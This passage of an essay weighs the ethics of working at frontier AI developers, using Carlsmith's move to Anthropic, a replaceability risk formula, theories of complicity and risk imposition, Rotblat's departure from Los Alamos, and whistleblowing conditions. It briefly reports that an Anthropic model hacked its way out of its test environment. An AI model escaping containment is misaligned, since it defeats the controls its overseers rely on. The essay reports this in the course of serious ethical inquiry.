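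Carlsmith nevertheless thinks that Anthropic probably does more good than harm. A company at the frontier can do some things better than outsiders can, such as studying the most advanced models, showing the public credible evidence of danger, setting an example of careful testing and backing sensible regulation. He thinks Anthropic is unusually likely to do these things, and that the value of doing them outweighs its part in speeding up the race. He feels worse about today's AI industry when he imagines it without Anthropic.

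That comparison is hard to make, as he admits, because it depends on what Anthropic's staff would be doing instead. If they would all be at OpenAI, the industry might be much the same, but with one fewer careful company. If many of them would be testing models for governments, the world might be safer without Anthropic.

Carlsmith doesn't rest his decision on this comparison. A person who joins a harmful institution will by default make it more effective, and so more harmful, but her own work can also reduce the harm. He thinks some people he knows are right to work on safety at institutions more likely than Anthropic to be doing net harm. He has the same intuition about some of Anthropic's safety researchers, including Hubinger. So even if Anthropic makes the world more dangerous, some people could still be right to work there. This is a good reply to people who judge every employee by the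 company's overall effect, though an intuition about admired colleagues is weak evidence that their work reduces the risk.

He concedes a good deal to his critics:

- He is less sure than he would like to be that Anthropic is good for the world.
- He distrusts arguments that rely on Anthropic doing the right thing at great cost to its business. A time may come when it should drop out of the race, and he wishes he were more confident that it would.
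- Anthropic already employs so many of the people who work on AI safety that they may start to think alike, or hesitate to criticise it.
- His colleagues, and his shares in the company, might distort his views, and the public might take his job as an endorsement.
- Most of the danger from misaligned AI may come from models that disobey the document he is helping to write, however good it is.

He also worried that the job would limit what he could say. He and Anthropic agreed that he needs its approval only for public writing about his work there. He has since published the essay *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, with a note that he was speaking only for himself, and that is some evidence that the arrangement works.

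Carlsmith's hopes for Anthropic faced an early test in April 2026. David Bau, an outside AI researcher, had always found it a little odd, even "convenient", that the company justified building dangerous systems by saying that someone less careful would otherwise do it. Then Anthropic found that its most powerful model was so good at hacking that it had broken out of its test environment, and held back the release despite strong demand. Bau (2026), in *Dario's Weird Race to the Top*, concluded that the company's approach was working, "at least so far". The decision counts in Anthropic's favour because the company gave up revenue. But delaying a product is a much smaller sacrifice than dropping out of the race, which is the case Carlsmith worries about. A company can also keep a model from its customers while using it to build the next one.

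### The case that nobody should take the job

Some people who share Carlsmith's fears tell engineers never to work at a frontier AI developer, even on safety. They argue that these companies mainly produce more capable AI and that none knows how to align superintelligence, so by default anyone who helps them brings a catastrophe closer.

Safety staff may do this too. Training with human feedback, which Wainwright helped develop on OpenAI's alignment team, made language models easier to control and much easier to sell. Other safety research could have the same effect. If researchers learn to supervise models that are better than people at some task, the company can train stronger models for that task. If they work out how a model functions internally, engineers may be able to make the next one cheaper.

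Respected safety researchers also make their employer look responsible, which helps it recruit idealistic engineers, reassure customers and argue against stricter laws. The company gets much of this benefit even if its managers ignore the researchers' advice, so the researchers with the best reputations may do the most harm in this way.

The critics also don't expect a new employee to change the company from inside. Competition sets the pace, and several safety-minded people who tried to influence OpenAI left. Someone who joins to warn about danger may never see the most sensitive information, because companies tend to reserve it for senior staff. If she does see it, she can probably give only one warning before the company moves her to other work. She may also keep waiting for clearer evidence until it is too late.

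These arguments are strong against taking a job at an AI company in the vague hope of steering it, but weaker against taking one with a narrow purpose, such as protecting model weights from theft. That work doesn't make the models more capable, and it prevents a specific harm whether or not managers listen to the person doing it.

If everyone who feared a catastrophe followed a blanket rule, people who didn't fear one would do all the building. Nobody at the company would argue for another month of testing or notice that a result looked alarming. Supporters of the rule can answer that a company without safety staff would lose its respectable image, find hiring harder and face tougher laws sooner. That might well happen, but nobody has shown that these effects would outweigh losing the people who do the tests.

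### A simple model

Carlsmith and his critics agree that a safety researcher removes some risk and adds some, but they disagree about the amounts. A rough calculation shows how much turns on them. It uses four quantities:

- H is the risk a person's work would add if nobody replaced her.
- r is the share of that added risk that would arise anyway if she left, because someone else would do the work.
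- S is the risk that her safety work and her influence on colleagues remove.
- s is the share of that benefit that a replacement would also provide.

If she stays, the chance of catastrophe changes by:

H × (1 − r) − S × (1 − s)

A positive result means that staying makes the world more dangerous. All the numbers below are invented and given as chances in a million. If the catastrophe is extinction, even one chance in a million amounts to about 8,000 expected deaths.

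Suppose Tom's pretraining work brings dangerous AI forward by one day, and that 100 more days of preparation would cut the chance of catastrophe from 10% to 9.9%. Losing one day then adds ten chances in a million of catastrophe, so H is 10. A replacement would do 80% as much harm. Tom also persuades his team to run a few extra safety tests, which his replacement wouldn't do, and these tests remove one chance in a million.

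Maya's testing removes six chances in a million. It also adds two, because it helps the company improve its models and look responsible. A replacement would remove three and add one.

| Person and assumption | Calculation | Change in risk if she or he stays, in chances per million |
|---|---|---|
| Tom | 10 × 0.2 − 1 | +1 |
| Tom, if a replacement would do 95% of his work | 10 × 0.05 − 1 | −0.5 |
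| Maya | 2 × 0.5 − 6 × 0.5 | −2 |
| Maya, if her work adds eight chances in a million | 8 × 0.5 − 6 × 0.5 | +1 |

Tom's result changes sign when replaceability passes 90%, and there is little evidence about which side of that line he is on. Finding out would require comparing a company's progress after an engineer left with the progress it would have made had he stayed. High pay is some evidence that engineers are hard to replace, since Anthropic would have less reason to pay them so much if the next applicant were just as good. But high pay may also attract more good applicants, which would make each engineer easier to replace.

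Maya's result doesn't depend on replaceability in the same way. Her replacement would do half of the harm and half of the good, so the factor of one half cancels out, and she makes the world safer if her work removes more risk (S) than it adds (H). The history of human feedback suggests that H can be large for safety research, but nobody has used that history to estimate the probability of a catastrophe, and well-informed people disagree even about whether the method did more good than harm.

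The same reasoning weakens Tom's defence. Replaceability can turn a harmful job into a helpful one only if a replacement would do a larger share of the harm than of the good. Tom therefore has to believe that many engineers could do his work but few would share his conscience. But more than a thousand staff of frontier AI developers signed the Pacing the Frontier statement, so his replacement might well share his concerns. If she would provide half of his good influence, his staying makes no difference even at 95% replaceability. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of course notes on Glover's essay, warns that people would use bad arguments about making no difference to rationalise terrible behaviour, so a well-paid engineer should be especially suspicious of assumptions that let him keep his job.

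Tom's H is even less certain than his replaceability. If 100 extra days would cut the chance of catastrophe from 10% to 9%, H is 100 instead of 10, and staying adds 19 chances in a million instead of one. H might also be negative. In *The Lab Built to Slow AI Down*, Dace reports Anthropic's argument that if one company pauses alone, with no way to verify that others do the same, the least cautious developers could take the lead. If that is right and Tom works for the most careful company, his work might reduce the risk by keeping that company ahead. But staff at several companies could each believe that their own employer is the most careful, and at most one of those companies can be.

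The formula also leaves out what people would do after they left. By staying, Maya cuts the risk by two chances in a million. If she could cut it by three at an independent testing organisation, she should move, even though her current job does some good. Carlsmith thinks finding better work elsewhere is the most likely reason he would leave Anthropic. Tom might do a great deal of good by resigning if he then used his knowledge to help a government regulate AI models, but little if he trained them for a rival.

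### Are senior researchers replaceable?

MacAskill assumed that many people compete for each job and that the runner-up is nearly as good as the winner. Those assumptions are reasonable for many graduate jobs, but they don't fit a researcher who is one of a few dozen people able to design a very large training run.

80,000 Hours, the careers organisation that MacAskill co-founded, once made replaceability central to its advice but later gave it less weight. Todd (2015), in *'Replaceability' isn't as important as you might think (or we've suggested)*, pointed out that when someone turns down a skilled job, employers often leave it empty because they can't find a suitable substitute. 80,000 Hours also told readers that people who suit a job well are probably not especially replaceable, and that anyone who uses replaceability to argue that someone's impact is small needs a much more detailed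 analysis.

Such an analysis has to look beyond the first replacement. In his thesis *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, Todd (2012) criticised comparing a worker only with her successor, because the successor usually leaves another job that someone else then fills. Suppose a famous pretraining researcher leaves Alpha, and Alpha replaces her with someone from Beta. Alpha may lose little, but Beta now has to fill a job. If it promotes a junior researcher and hires a physicist to do the junior's job, the industry has swapped one of its best people for a beginner. Alpha's quick recovery would make her look replaceable, even though the industry as a whole had slowed a little.

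Suppose her H is 100, that only 30% of her work would happen without her, and that she removes 20 chances in a million through her influence on the company, none of which a replacement would provide. Staying then adds 50 chances in a million (70 minus 20), so she can't say that her choice makes no difference. Her influence would have to remove more than 70 to justify her job. She may have that much influence, since managers listen to people who are hard to replace.

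Junior staff can also become hard to replace if they act together. Glover rejected the question "What if everyone did that?" as a test for one person's choice, since the others may not follow, but it becomes the right question when they really might. A company can replace one member of Tom's team within weeks, but it would struggle to replace half the team at once. So even if Tom would achieve little by resigning alone, fifty engineers might achieve a lot by credibly threatening to leave unless the company delayed a training run.

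### What changes when AI does the research?

AI systems already do much of the work that a replacement would otherwise do. According to Anthropic figures reported by Dace, the company's AI writes more than 80% of the code added to its production software, up from a low single-digit percentage in early 2025. A typical engineer there now adds about eight times as much code per day as in 2024.

This could make Tom more important to the company if AI helps each engineer achieve more, or less important if the company can give his tasks to more copies of its model. Eight times as much code doesn't mean eight times as much progress, because some of the code may be trivial and computing power may limit the research. But if Tom's H did rise from 10 to 80 while his replaceability stayed at 80%, staying would add 15 chances in a million instead of one. If his replaceability also rose to 98%, staying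 would add only 0.6 chances in a million.

Engineers who do routine work will probably become easier to replace first. The people who choose which experiments to run, or who decide whether to trust a model's results, may remain scarce longer. Anyone who hopes to slow a company down by withholding their work therefore has a reason to act before the company can manage without them.

Automation also changes what the company loses when someone leaves. An AI system might do all of Tom's engineering, but it might not object to a reckless launch or tell a regulator about a failed test. As AI takes over more of the engineering, staying adds less to the danger, and more of each employee's value comes from their ability to object or report what is happening. That strengthens the case for staying, but only for people who would speak up.

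## Can the work be wrong even if staying does more good?

Comparing the risk Maya removes with the risk she adds settles what she should do only if the right choice is whichever one leaves the world safest. Many philosophers think a person can also do wrong by taking part in a bad project, even if the project would go just as badly without her. They call this complicity, which means moral responsibility for contributing to a wrong or harm done mainly by others.

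In *Complicity* (2000), the philosopher Christopher Kutz observed that large groups cause many of the worst harms of modern life, but their individual members rarely make a difference. He argued that if people were accountable only for their own effects, nobody would be accountable for these harms.

One of his examples is the Allied bombing of Dresden in 1945, which killed tens of thousands of civilians. So many planes took part that an airman could say, perhaps truthfully, that the same number would have died without him. Levine, in *Christopher Kutz on Complicity*, thinks something would be morally wrong with an airman who said this and therefore didn't care what had happened.

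Kutz concluded that anyone who intentionally takes part in a group's actions is accountable for the harm the group causes, "independently of the actual difference I make". So Tom, who trains large models, can't escape accountability by pointing out that his company would replace him. But being accountable doesn't always mean deserving punishment. Levine suggests that the airmen owed regret and self-scrutiny, and perhaps active support for peace with Germany after the war.

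Tom might answer that he intends to take part in building a useful product, not in a catastrophe. Lawson (2013) extends Kutz's principle to cover such cases, arguing that people are to blame for a collective harm if they knowingly participate in it. Tom puts the chance of losing control of a future model at 10%, so he can hardly plead ignorance. However, the principle doesn't settle whether he should resign, or how much more he has to answer for than the person who cooks his lunch.

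### How complicit is each employee?

Chiara Lepora, a doctor with Médecins Sans Frontières, and the philosopher Robert Goodin tried to measure degrees of complicity. Their book grew out of a conversation in a war-torn country, where a young soldier asked Lepora whether he should use condoms when committing rape. She said yes. Her answer might have spared his victims a disease, but she wondered whether it had also made her complicit.

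In their summary, *On complicity and compromise* (2017), Lepora and Goodin define complicity narrowly, as a secondary contribution, at least potentially causal, to a wrong that someone else commits. People who carry out a wrong together are more than complicit; they are "co-principals", and each bears full responsibility. Someone who only pardons a wrong after it is over may not be complicit, because the pardon contributes nothing to it. Someone who contributes knowingly is complicit even if she doesn't share the wrongdoer's aims.

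In *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), they make an accomplice's blame depend on four factors. The web page *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* prints the formula in symbols:

CB = (RF*BF*CF) + (RF*SP)

- CB is how much blame the person deserves for her complicity.
- RF, the responsibility factor, depends on whether she acted voluntarily, and whether she knew, or could and should have known, that she was contributing and that the thing she contributed to was wrong.
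- BF, the badness factor, is how bad the main wrong is.
- CF, the contribution factor, covers how central her part was, how close it came to the final act, whether she could reverse it, and how much she helped with the planning.
- SP is how far she shares the wrongdoers' purpose.

RF, which measures responsibility, appears in both halves of the formula, so a person with no responsibility gets no blame. A bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint contributes to the robbery, but his RF is zero.

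This example applies the formula to a frontier AI developer and assumes for now that the company does wrong by racing to build ever more powerful models that may kill everyone. Nobody there wants a catastrophe, so the purpose we score is winning the race despite the danger. The scores in the table are invented. BF and SP run from 0 to 10, and RF and CF run from 0 to 1.

| Role | RF | BF | CF | SP | CB |
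|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining researcher | 0.9 | 10 | 0.6 | 3 | 8.1 |
| Product engineer | 0.8 | 10 | 0.3 | 2 | 4.0 |
| Safety researcher | 1.0 | 10 | 0.2 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Office cook | 0.2 | 10 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.02 |

The safety researcher has the highest responsibility score because she knows most about the danger. That may seem unfair to her, but avoiding the subject does little to lower the product engineer's score, since he could easily have found out about the danger. The cook helps a little by keeping engineers at their desks through dinner, but it is hard to see how a catastrophe would depend on that.

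Assigning the contribution scores takes the most judgment. If the safety researcher's methods make the next model much more capable, as training with human feedback did, her CF might be 0.6 and her score 6, higher than the product engineer's. Replaceability also matters. Lepora and Goodin call a contribution essential if the wrong could not have happened without it in any similar situation, and potentially essential if the wrong depends on it in only some of the ways events could go, as with a backup assassin who turns out not to be needed. An engineer the company could easily replace is therefore less central, but she still contributes.

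The arithmetic deserves less trust than the factors. If SP ran from 0 to 1 instead of 0 to 10, sharing the company's purpose would barely affect anyone's score, and the book's verbal version of the formula fits either scale. The formula also adds the same amount for sharing the purpose of a massacre as for sharing the purpose of a petty theft, unless the scorer adjusts for this. A review, *On Complicity and Compromise by Chiara Lepora and Robert E. Goodin*, describes the framework as "a bit clunky" but likely to help people think through their predicament.

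A harsher critic could object that the pretraining researcher is a co-principal, like the lookout in a gang of bank robbers, rather than an accomplice. If the wrong is training a dangerous model, she commits it herself, together with her colleagues, and a formula for accomplices would understate her blame.

Even a high score doesn't show that someone should leave. Lepora and Goodin wrote that being complicit "may be the best thing to do in a bad situation". But they thought that a person who chooses the lesser evil has still done something bad and has "a case to answer", even if her intentions are pure and the results are good. If they are right, a safety researcher can be right to stay and still owe the public an explanation for her part in building the models.

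### Risking people's lives without asking them

Someone can be complicit only in a wrong. AI hasn't killed everyone and may never do so, so critics have to show that creating the danger is itself wrong. They could argue, for example, that nobody may impose a serious risk of death on people who haven't consented to it.

Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi waiting at a canal bridge that has started to lift. The driver asks the family in his car whether he should try to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing them all. Any sane family would say no. Häggström points out that the driver at least asked his passengers, while Sam Altman has asked few, if any, of the eight billion people whose lives OpenAI may be risking.

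Imposing a risk on someone can be wrong even if nobody gets hurt. Smith's *Probability, Normalcy and the Right Against Risk Imposition* describes a man who plays Russian roulette on a sleeping person. The chamber is empty and the sleeper never finds out, but the man has still violated the sleeper's rights.

But a right against every risk would forbid almost everything. Smith points out that making toast carries a tiny risk, perhaps one in billions, of starting a fire that kills a neighbour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a strict right against risk would forbid driving through a town. Decker, in *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses such examples against people who oppose advanced AI on principle. He argues that we all endanger others when we drive to work or pass on the flu, so objecting to risk as such can't settle the matter, and the two sides have to argue about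 the numbers.

He is right about that, but the numbers don't support Hubinger's employer. About 40,000 people die on American roads each year, or one person in 8,500. Over ten years, drivers together impose about a one in 850 risk of death on the average American. Hubinger puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, which is at least 85 times as high. That is much closer to the 17% risk in Russian roulette with a six-shot revolver. Flying is an even worse comparison than driving, because the passengers choose to board and the people below face a minute risk. Someone who thinks the danger from AI is one in a billion could compare it to an everyday risk, but Hubinger's estimate is far too high for that.

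Whether it is wrong to impose a risk doesn't depend only on the risk's size. Smith imagines a man who picks a revolver at random from 100,000, only one of which holds a bullet, and fires it at someone for fun. The chance of killing is one in 600,000, but he clearly shouldn't do it. Risks that are small for each person can also add up. If a factory owner dumps poison in a river and gives each of a million people a one-in-a-million chance of harm, the chance that he harms at least one of them is nearly two in three.

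According to the encyclopedia, the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson would allow people to expose someone to a risk if it is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. This test explains why driving is usually acceptable. Other people's cars put a pedestrian at risk, but she may drive too, and she benefits from ambulances and full shops. Even this case is less settled than it looks. *Autonomous Vehicles and the Ethics of Driving* observes that philosophers have mostly assumed that driving is permissible and have given the question little critical attention.

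AI development has more trouble passing Hansson's test. A farmer in Peru might benefit greatly from medicines that AI helps to discover. But she can't opt out of the risk, she imposes no similar risk on engineers in San Francisco, and nobody could compensate her if humanity went extinct. Defenders of the companies can reply that the benefits might outweigh all this, even for her. Häggström cites the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who would accept a 2% chance of extinction from AI because AI might save us from the many other things that threaten humanity. But nobody has asked the farmer, who might accept only a much lower chance.

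Asking everyone isn't practical either, because one person's refusal could stop a project that affects millions. Häggström therefore asks for democratic rather than individual consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. He saw nothing like this in August 2025. Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* similarly criticizes companies that praise democracy while deploying dangerous technology without the people's consent.

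The companies can answer that elected governments could stop them at any time and have chosen not to. That is some evidence that the public tolerates the work, but voters can't give informed consent to dangers that only the companies' staff know about, and American voters can't consent for people in other countries.

Some critics don't trust the builders to weigh the risk on everyone else's behalf. *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, claims that many AI developers lean towards utilitarianism, the view that we should maximise total wellbeing, and might risk human extinction to fill the cosmos with blissful AIs. That is a sweeping claim about other people's motives, and Carlsmith, for example, cares a great deal about the far future but thinks this strengthens the case for delay. But the argument from consent applies even to builders with ordinary values, just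 as the taxi driver should ask his passengers even if he is sensible.

Carlsmith accepts much of this argument. When he joined Anthropic, he wrote that private companies should never have the power to put all of humanity in such danger, and that he supports efforts to keep them from getting it. He added that in an ideal world, no single government or international project would have that power either.

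He reconciles this with his job by separating what the world should allow from what one company should do in the world as it is. He wants enforceable global limits, but he doesn't think it follows that Anthropic should shut down while others carry on. He also rejects the argument that Anthropic should act as it wants every company to act, because some of the others seem determined to race regardless of what anyone else does.

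Whether this answers the argument from consent depends on how Anthropic's work changes the total risk. Suppose two men plan to fire at a sleeping woman. The first man's shot has a 10% chance of killing her, and the second's has a 20% chance. If the first man can stop the second only by firing first, she might prefer that he did. If the second will fire regardless, the first man's shot raises her risk from 20% to 28%, and he can't excuse himself by pointing to the second. Carlsmith tentatively believes that Anthropic is more like the first man in the case where firing stops the second.

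He also admits that a job can have good effects and still be morally forbidden. He again relies mostly on his intuition about colleagues he admires, which won't persuade anyone with the opposite intuition.

### George the chemist

Bernard Williams's best-known argument on this subject is about the person who takes the job, not the people at risk. In Smart and Williams's *Utilitarianism For and Against* (1973), he imagined George, a chemist in poor health who has just finished his doctorate and can't find work. His wife has to support the family, and the strain is harming their small children. An older colleague offers him a decently paid job researching chemical and biological weapons, as the University of Notre Dame's *Bernard Williams, “Against Utilitarianism”* recounts. George says he can't accept because he opposes such weapons. The colleague replies that the job and the laboratory will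 remain even if he refuses, and that the next candidate would pursue the research more eagerly.

In Williams's example, George should accept the job if we judge by consequences, because his family would be better off and the research would go more slowly. Williams thought this was the wrong answer. Two years later, Glover invented a weapons scientist who faces nearly the same choice.

Williams had two objections to utilitarianism, according to Pomona College's *Utilitarianism and Integrity* (2021). Utilitarians make George responsible for too much, because they count what an enthusiastic rival would do as a result of his refusal. They also leave no room for his integrity. George has built his life partly around opposing these weapons. If he must drop that commitment whenever doing so would do more good, Williams argued, his actions no longer come from the convictions that make him who he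 is.

Williams didn't think integrity always takes priority. In a second case, a captain will kill twenty prisoners unless a traveller called Jim kills one of them. Williams thought Jim should probably kill the one, but that this was less obvious than utilitarians suppose.

A consequentialist can reply that George is being self-indulgent. The people these weapons might kill would presumably prefer a reluctant chemist to a keen one, even if the job damaged his sense of himself. If George cares about stopping chemical warfare, slowing the research would serve his own commitment too. Consequentialists can also count the misery he would feel at work, and the chance that he would do the job badly or gradually lose his scruples. Williams replied that counting George's misery treats his convictions as unpleasant feelings, when to George they are beliefs about what is right.

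George's case fits some AI staff much better than others. Maya has no objection to AI as such, and she may have built her life around preventing disasters. Integrity could then be a reason for her to stay. It counts most against staying for someone like Tom, if he has come to think that nobody should be training these models but keeps telling himself that a replacement would be worse. Tom also has less excuse than George, because he could easily find other well-paid work.

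### Why Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, worked on the atomic bomb at Los Alamos because he feared Hitler would get one first and hoped an Allied bomb would deter him from using it. In *Rotblat Account*, he recalled a dinner in March 1944 at which General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, said its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets, then America's allies. Late that year Rotblat learned that Germany had abandoned its bomb project. His reason for working on the bomb was gone, so he asked to leave.

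Security officers accused Joseph Rotblat of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. He showed that the evidence was largely invented, but they still forbade him to tell anyone why he was leaving. His official excuse was worry about his wife, who was in Poland. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. Holdren, in *Retrospective*, calls him the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds once it was clear that Germany would fail to build a bomb.

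Rotblat asked others why they had stayed. Most often they mentioned scientific curiosity and said that the debate over the bomb's use should wait until after the first test. Others wanted to wait until Japan had surrendered, because the bomb might save American lives. Some agreed that the work should have stopped but feared for their careers. He thought that these people had a social conscience but were a minority, and that most of the scientists were content to let others decide how to use their work.

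Many AI staff justify building a dangerous technology much as Rotblat did, by saying that someone worse may build it first. But Germany had abandoned its bomb project by the time he left, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind still have several rivals, including in China. His example therefore supports leaving once the reason for staying no longer holds, but gives much less support for leaving before then. The bomb was also a weapon meant to kill people, whereas most AI staff hope that their models will cure diseases and do useful work. And Los Alamos had no real equivalent of Maya's job, which lets her make the product itself less likely to cause a disaster.

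His case also doesn't show that leaving works better than staying. The project finished the bomb without him, and his colleagues couldn't learn from his reasons because of the gag. Some who stayed did object. In June 1945, a Chicago committee led by James Franck urged the Secretary of War not to use the bomb on Japan without warning, but the United States destroyed Hiroshima two months later. Rotblat campaigned against nuclear weapons for decades and shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize. Yet he wrote forty years after the war that he couldn't guarantee he would act differently in a similar situation.

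### Conditions for staying, and for leaving

People who think that some staff may stay usually attach conditions. The first is due diligence. Rotblat discovered what Groves wanted the bomb for by chance, over dinner, after he had joined. An AI engineer can learn more before she accepts an offer by checking what the company has lobbied for, whether it has kept its earlier safety promises, and what former staff say about it. If she later learns that its lobbyists are fighting reasonable regulation, she should object.

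Carlsmith explained his reasons for joining Anthropic in unusual detail, but he also wrote that he would plausibly have pushed harder for regulation than the company had, and that he didn't know the details of its policy advocacy. That is a large gap in knowledge to start work with for someone who believes that regulation is the real solution.

The choice of role matters because of the contribution factor. An engineer who wants to reduce the danger can look for work on testing or security and turn down a job in pretraining, even if it pays more. She has to keep checking how people use her work, because they could start using it to improve capabilities even if her job title stays the same.

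An employee can also stay but refuse particular tasks. Tom might agree to maintain existing models but refuse to start a larger training run until the safety team has finished its tests. His manager could give the task to someone else, so refusing works best when several people do it together, or when their contracts protect it, as DeepMind's union organisers want. Refusing also doesn't remove responsibility for earlier work. On Lepora and Goodin's view, a man who helps plan a robbery and then backs out is not one of the robbers, but he was a full partner in the conspiracy and is still complicit in the robbery. By the same reasoning, if Tom designed the training run, he would still be complicit in it even if he refused to start it.

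The last condition is that she decide in advance what would make her leave. Carlsmith has a fairly clear red line about speech. If the job stops him from writing in public as much as he wants, he will treat that as a strong reason to leave. He is vaguer about the danger itself and hasn't said what would show that Anthropic should drop out of the race.

Speaking only for himself, Holden Karnofsky, who also works at Anthropic, told the interviewer Rob Wiblin that he couldn't name a test result that would make him stop if he ran an AI company. He said clear signs that a very powerful model was trying to do harm would be enough. In less clear cases, his decision would depend on whether a pause would lead governments and other companies to act, or whether they would laugh and carry on.

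That is a sensible way to run a company but a poor red line for an employee, because she can always find a reason to think the moment hasn't come. The scientists at Los Alamos who planned to speak up after the first test, or after Japan's defeat, kept putting off the decision. Häggström describes a similar problem with risk limits. If a company accepts a 2% chance of extinction each time it releases a model, each release looks no riskier than the last, but after 35 of them humanity is more likely to be extinct than alive. An employee who asks only whether this month is much worse than last month may never leave.

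A useful red line names something she will be able to observe, such as "I'll leave if we release a model that failed our own virus test before anyone has fixed the problem." "I'll leave if the company becomes reckless" is almost useless, since she will probably get used to whatever the company does. She can write her red line down with a date, give a copy to a friend outside the industry, and keep enough savings to act on it. She may later have a good reason to move the line, such as learning that the virus test is faulty, but she should be able to convince the friend, who doesn't work at the company or own shares in it.

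## Is there a duty to speak, and is it fair to ask for protection first?

An employee whose company hasn't yet crossed her red line still has to decide whether to tell outsiders what worries her. Philosophers have long argued about when whistleblowing is permissible and when silence would be wrong. Their usual examples involve cars, banks and rockets, where somebody had a memo or a test report, but many AI staff have no such evidence.

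Suppose Tom, who trains large models, now thinks building ever more capable AI is too risky. He has watched models behave in ways nobody on his team predicted, and he finds the general arguments for danger convincing. Maya still has her unpublished virus test, but Tom can't point to a falsified report or a broken rule.

### De George's five conditions

The business ethicist Richard De George proposed the best-known test. In *DeGeorge's Conditions*, Lee quotes De George's original rule of thumb for engineers. Meeting the first three conditions below makes it permissible to go public about an unsafe product, and also meeting the last two makes it a duty.

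| Condition | Tom | Maya |
|---|---|---|
| The product will do serious harm | Arguably: he puts the chance of losing control at 10% | Yes, if the model would make an attack much more likely |
| The employee has told her superiors | Easy to meet, but they may already agree with him | Easy to meet |
| She has exhausted the internal channels, including the board | He can meet it | She can meet it if the release isn't imminent |
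| She has documents that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer | No | Yes, if the result holds up |
| There is strong evidence that going public will prevent the harm | No | Perhaps: publicity might force the company to delay |

Tom can meet the first condition even though he thinks his company will probably keep control of its models. A strict reader might disagree, but nobody would apply the condition that strictly to a car with a one in ten chance of exploding.

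The next two conditions suit a company whose managers don't know about a danger or don't care. Tom's managers may have signed Pacing the Frontier. He could warn the directors that AI might kill everyone, hear that they fear the same thing, and so exhaust the internal channels without changing anything.

So De George's original rule permits Tom to speak but doesn't oblige him to. Other versions are stricter. Novakovic (2023), in *Corporate whistleblowing*, lists documented evidence among the conditions for permission. That condition makes sense for someone who wants to publish her employer's secrets, but it would be strange to impose it on Tom, who only wants to give his opinion. According to *A justification of whistleblowing*, people who disclose information should be informative and truthful and offer evidence. Tom can meet the first two requirements by making clear that he is reporting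 his own judgment and saying how many of his colleagues share it.

The last condition fits Tom's case worst. De George based his theory on preventing harm, yet this condition doesn't depend on how much harm a warning might prevent. Suppose Tom's warning would lower the chance of human extinction by one in a million. He would be far from having strong evidence that it would succeed, but it would save about 8,000 lives on average, more than most product recalls could. TU Delft's *When is whistle blowing morally required?* gives a weaker version, in which the warning need only "probably" prevent the harm without unreasonable sacrifice, but Tom's warning wouldn't meet that condition either.

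De George's defenders can fairly reply that if tiny chances of preventing enormous harms created duties, anyone with a frightening enough theory would have to go public, and nobody could pick out the warnings that mattered. Tom also can't tell whether his chance is one in a million or one in a billion, or whether his warning would make governments race harder.

Maya comes much closer to having a duty to speak, but whether she has one depends on what she would lose by speaking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Business Ethics* connects De George's view to a general rule that people needn't make huge personal sacrifices for others, even when a lot is at stake. Its example is Tyler Shultz, who reported the blood-testing company Theranos to a regulator. The company's lawyers pursued him and his family, who spent hundreds of thousands of dollars. If Maya faces the same treatment, and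 the regulator would probably ignore her, she is allowed to stay silent.

Protection would add to Maya's duties as well as her rights, because she would lose her best excuse for saying nothing if her employer could no longer ruin her.

### Davis and the duty not to be an accomplice

The philosopher Michael Davis thought this approach missed what makes silence wrong. He discussed Roger Boisjoly, an engineer who had argued against launching the space shuttle *Challenger* in January 1986. After it exploded, Boisjoly told a presidential commission what had happened. His testimony could not save the seven astronauts, so De George's last condition can't easily explain why he ought to have testified.

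Oxford University Press' *Whistleblowing* quotes Davis's argument that the obligation to speak comes "from complicity in wrongdoing rather than from the ability to prevent harm". In Davis's view, an employee must speak if she believes that her organisation is doing something seriously wrong and that her work will contribute to it unless she reveals what she knows. The duty applies only if she works there voluntarily, her information comes from that work, and her beliefs are justified and true.

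Tom meets some of these conditions more easily than De George's. He works voluntarily, his work plainly contributes to the models, and he doesn't need a document. But he must be right that the project is seriously wrong, which depends on whether a company may impose such a risk on people who haven't agreed to it.

Tom has more trouble meeting the requirement to reveal what he knows. The general arguments for danger are already public. His inside knowledge is mostly that he and his colleagues are frightened, and Hubinger and Marks have already said so publicly. Adding his name might help, but Davis's theory was designed for people with something to disclose.

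Davis's account also has an awkward consequence if Tom speaks and then goes on building. If the company has been hiding the danger from the public, Tom's silence helps it do so, and he can end his part in the deception by speaking, even if he keeps his job. But if the wrong is building the models at all, he is just as complicit after publishing a warning as he was before, and only stopping would help. Davis therefore gives Tom's critics good grounds to say he should stop, but no grounds for leaving him unprotected if he speaks.

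Davis's theory also makes it too easy to escape the duty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the theory covers only current insiders, which leaves out famous whistleblowers such as Edward Snowden. It would also leave out the eight Right to Warn signatories who had already quit. Tom could avoid his duty by resigning quietly, even though the models he helped train would still be running.

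A theory based on people's past contributions would handle this better. Boot's *Obligatory Whistleblowing*, which is about government wrongdoing, describes an obligation of remedy that whistleblowing is sometimes the best way to meet. People deserve blame for ignoring this obligation, but other moral reasons can outweigh it, such as the harm a disclosure would do. If engineers can have such obligations too, Tom would still have his after quitting.

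Maya's case is easier for Davis. Suppose her company publishes a reassuring safety report that includes her harmless results and omits the virus test. Her work would then make a misleading report more convincing, and she would have a duty to correct it even if no one acts on what she says.

### Promises and loyalty

Maya promised to keep her company's secrets, and the company has relied on that promise. Novakovic argues that even a justified breach can leave a "moral residue", so the whistleblower still owes an apology or some other repair. Whether Maya also owes the company loyalty is more controversial. Many business ethicists think employees owe their employers loyalty, while others see employment as an exchange of labour for money, which leaves little for her to betray.

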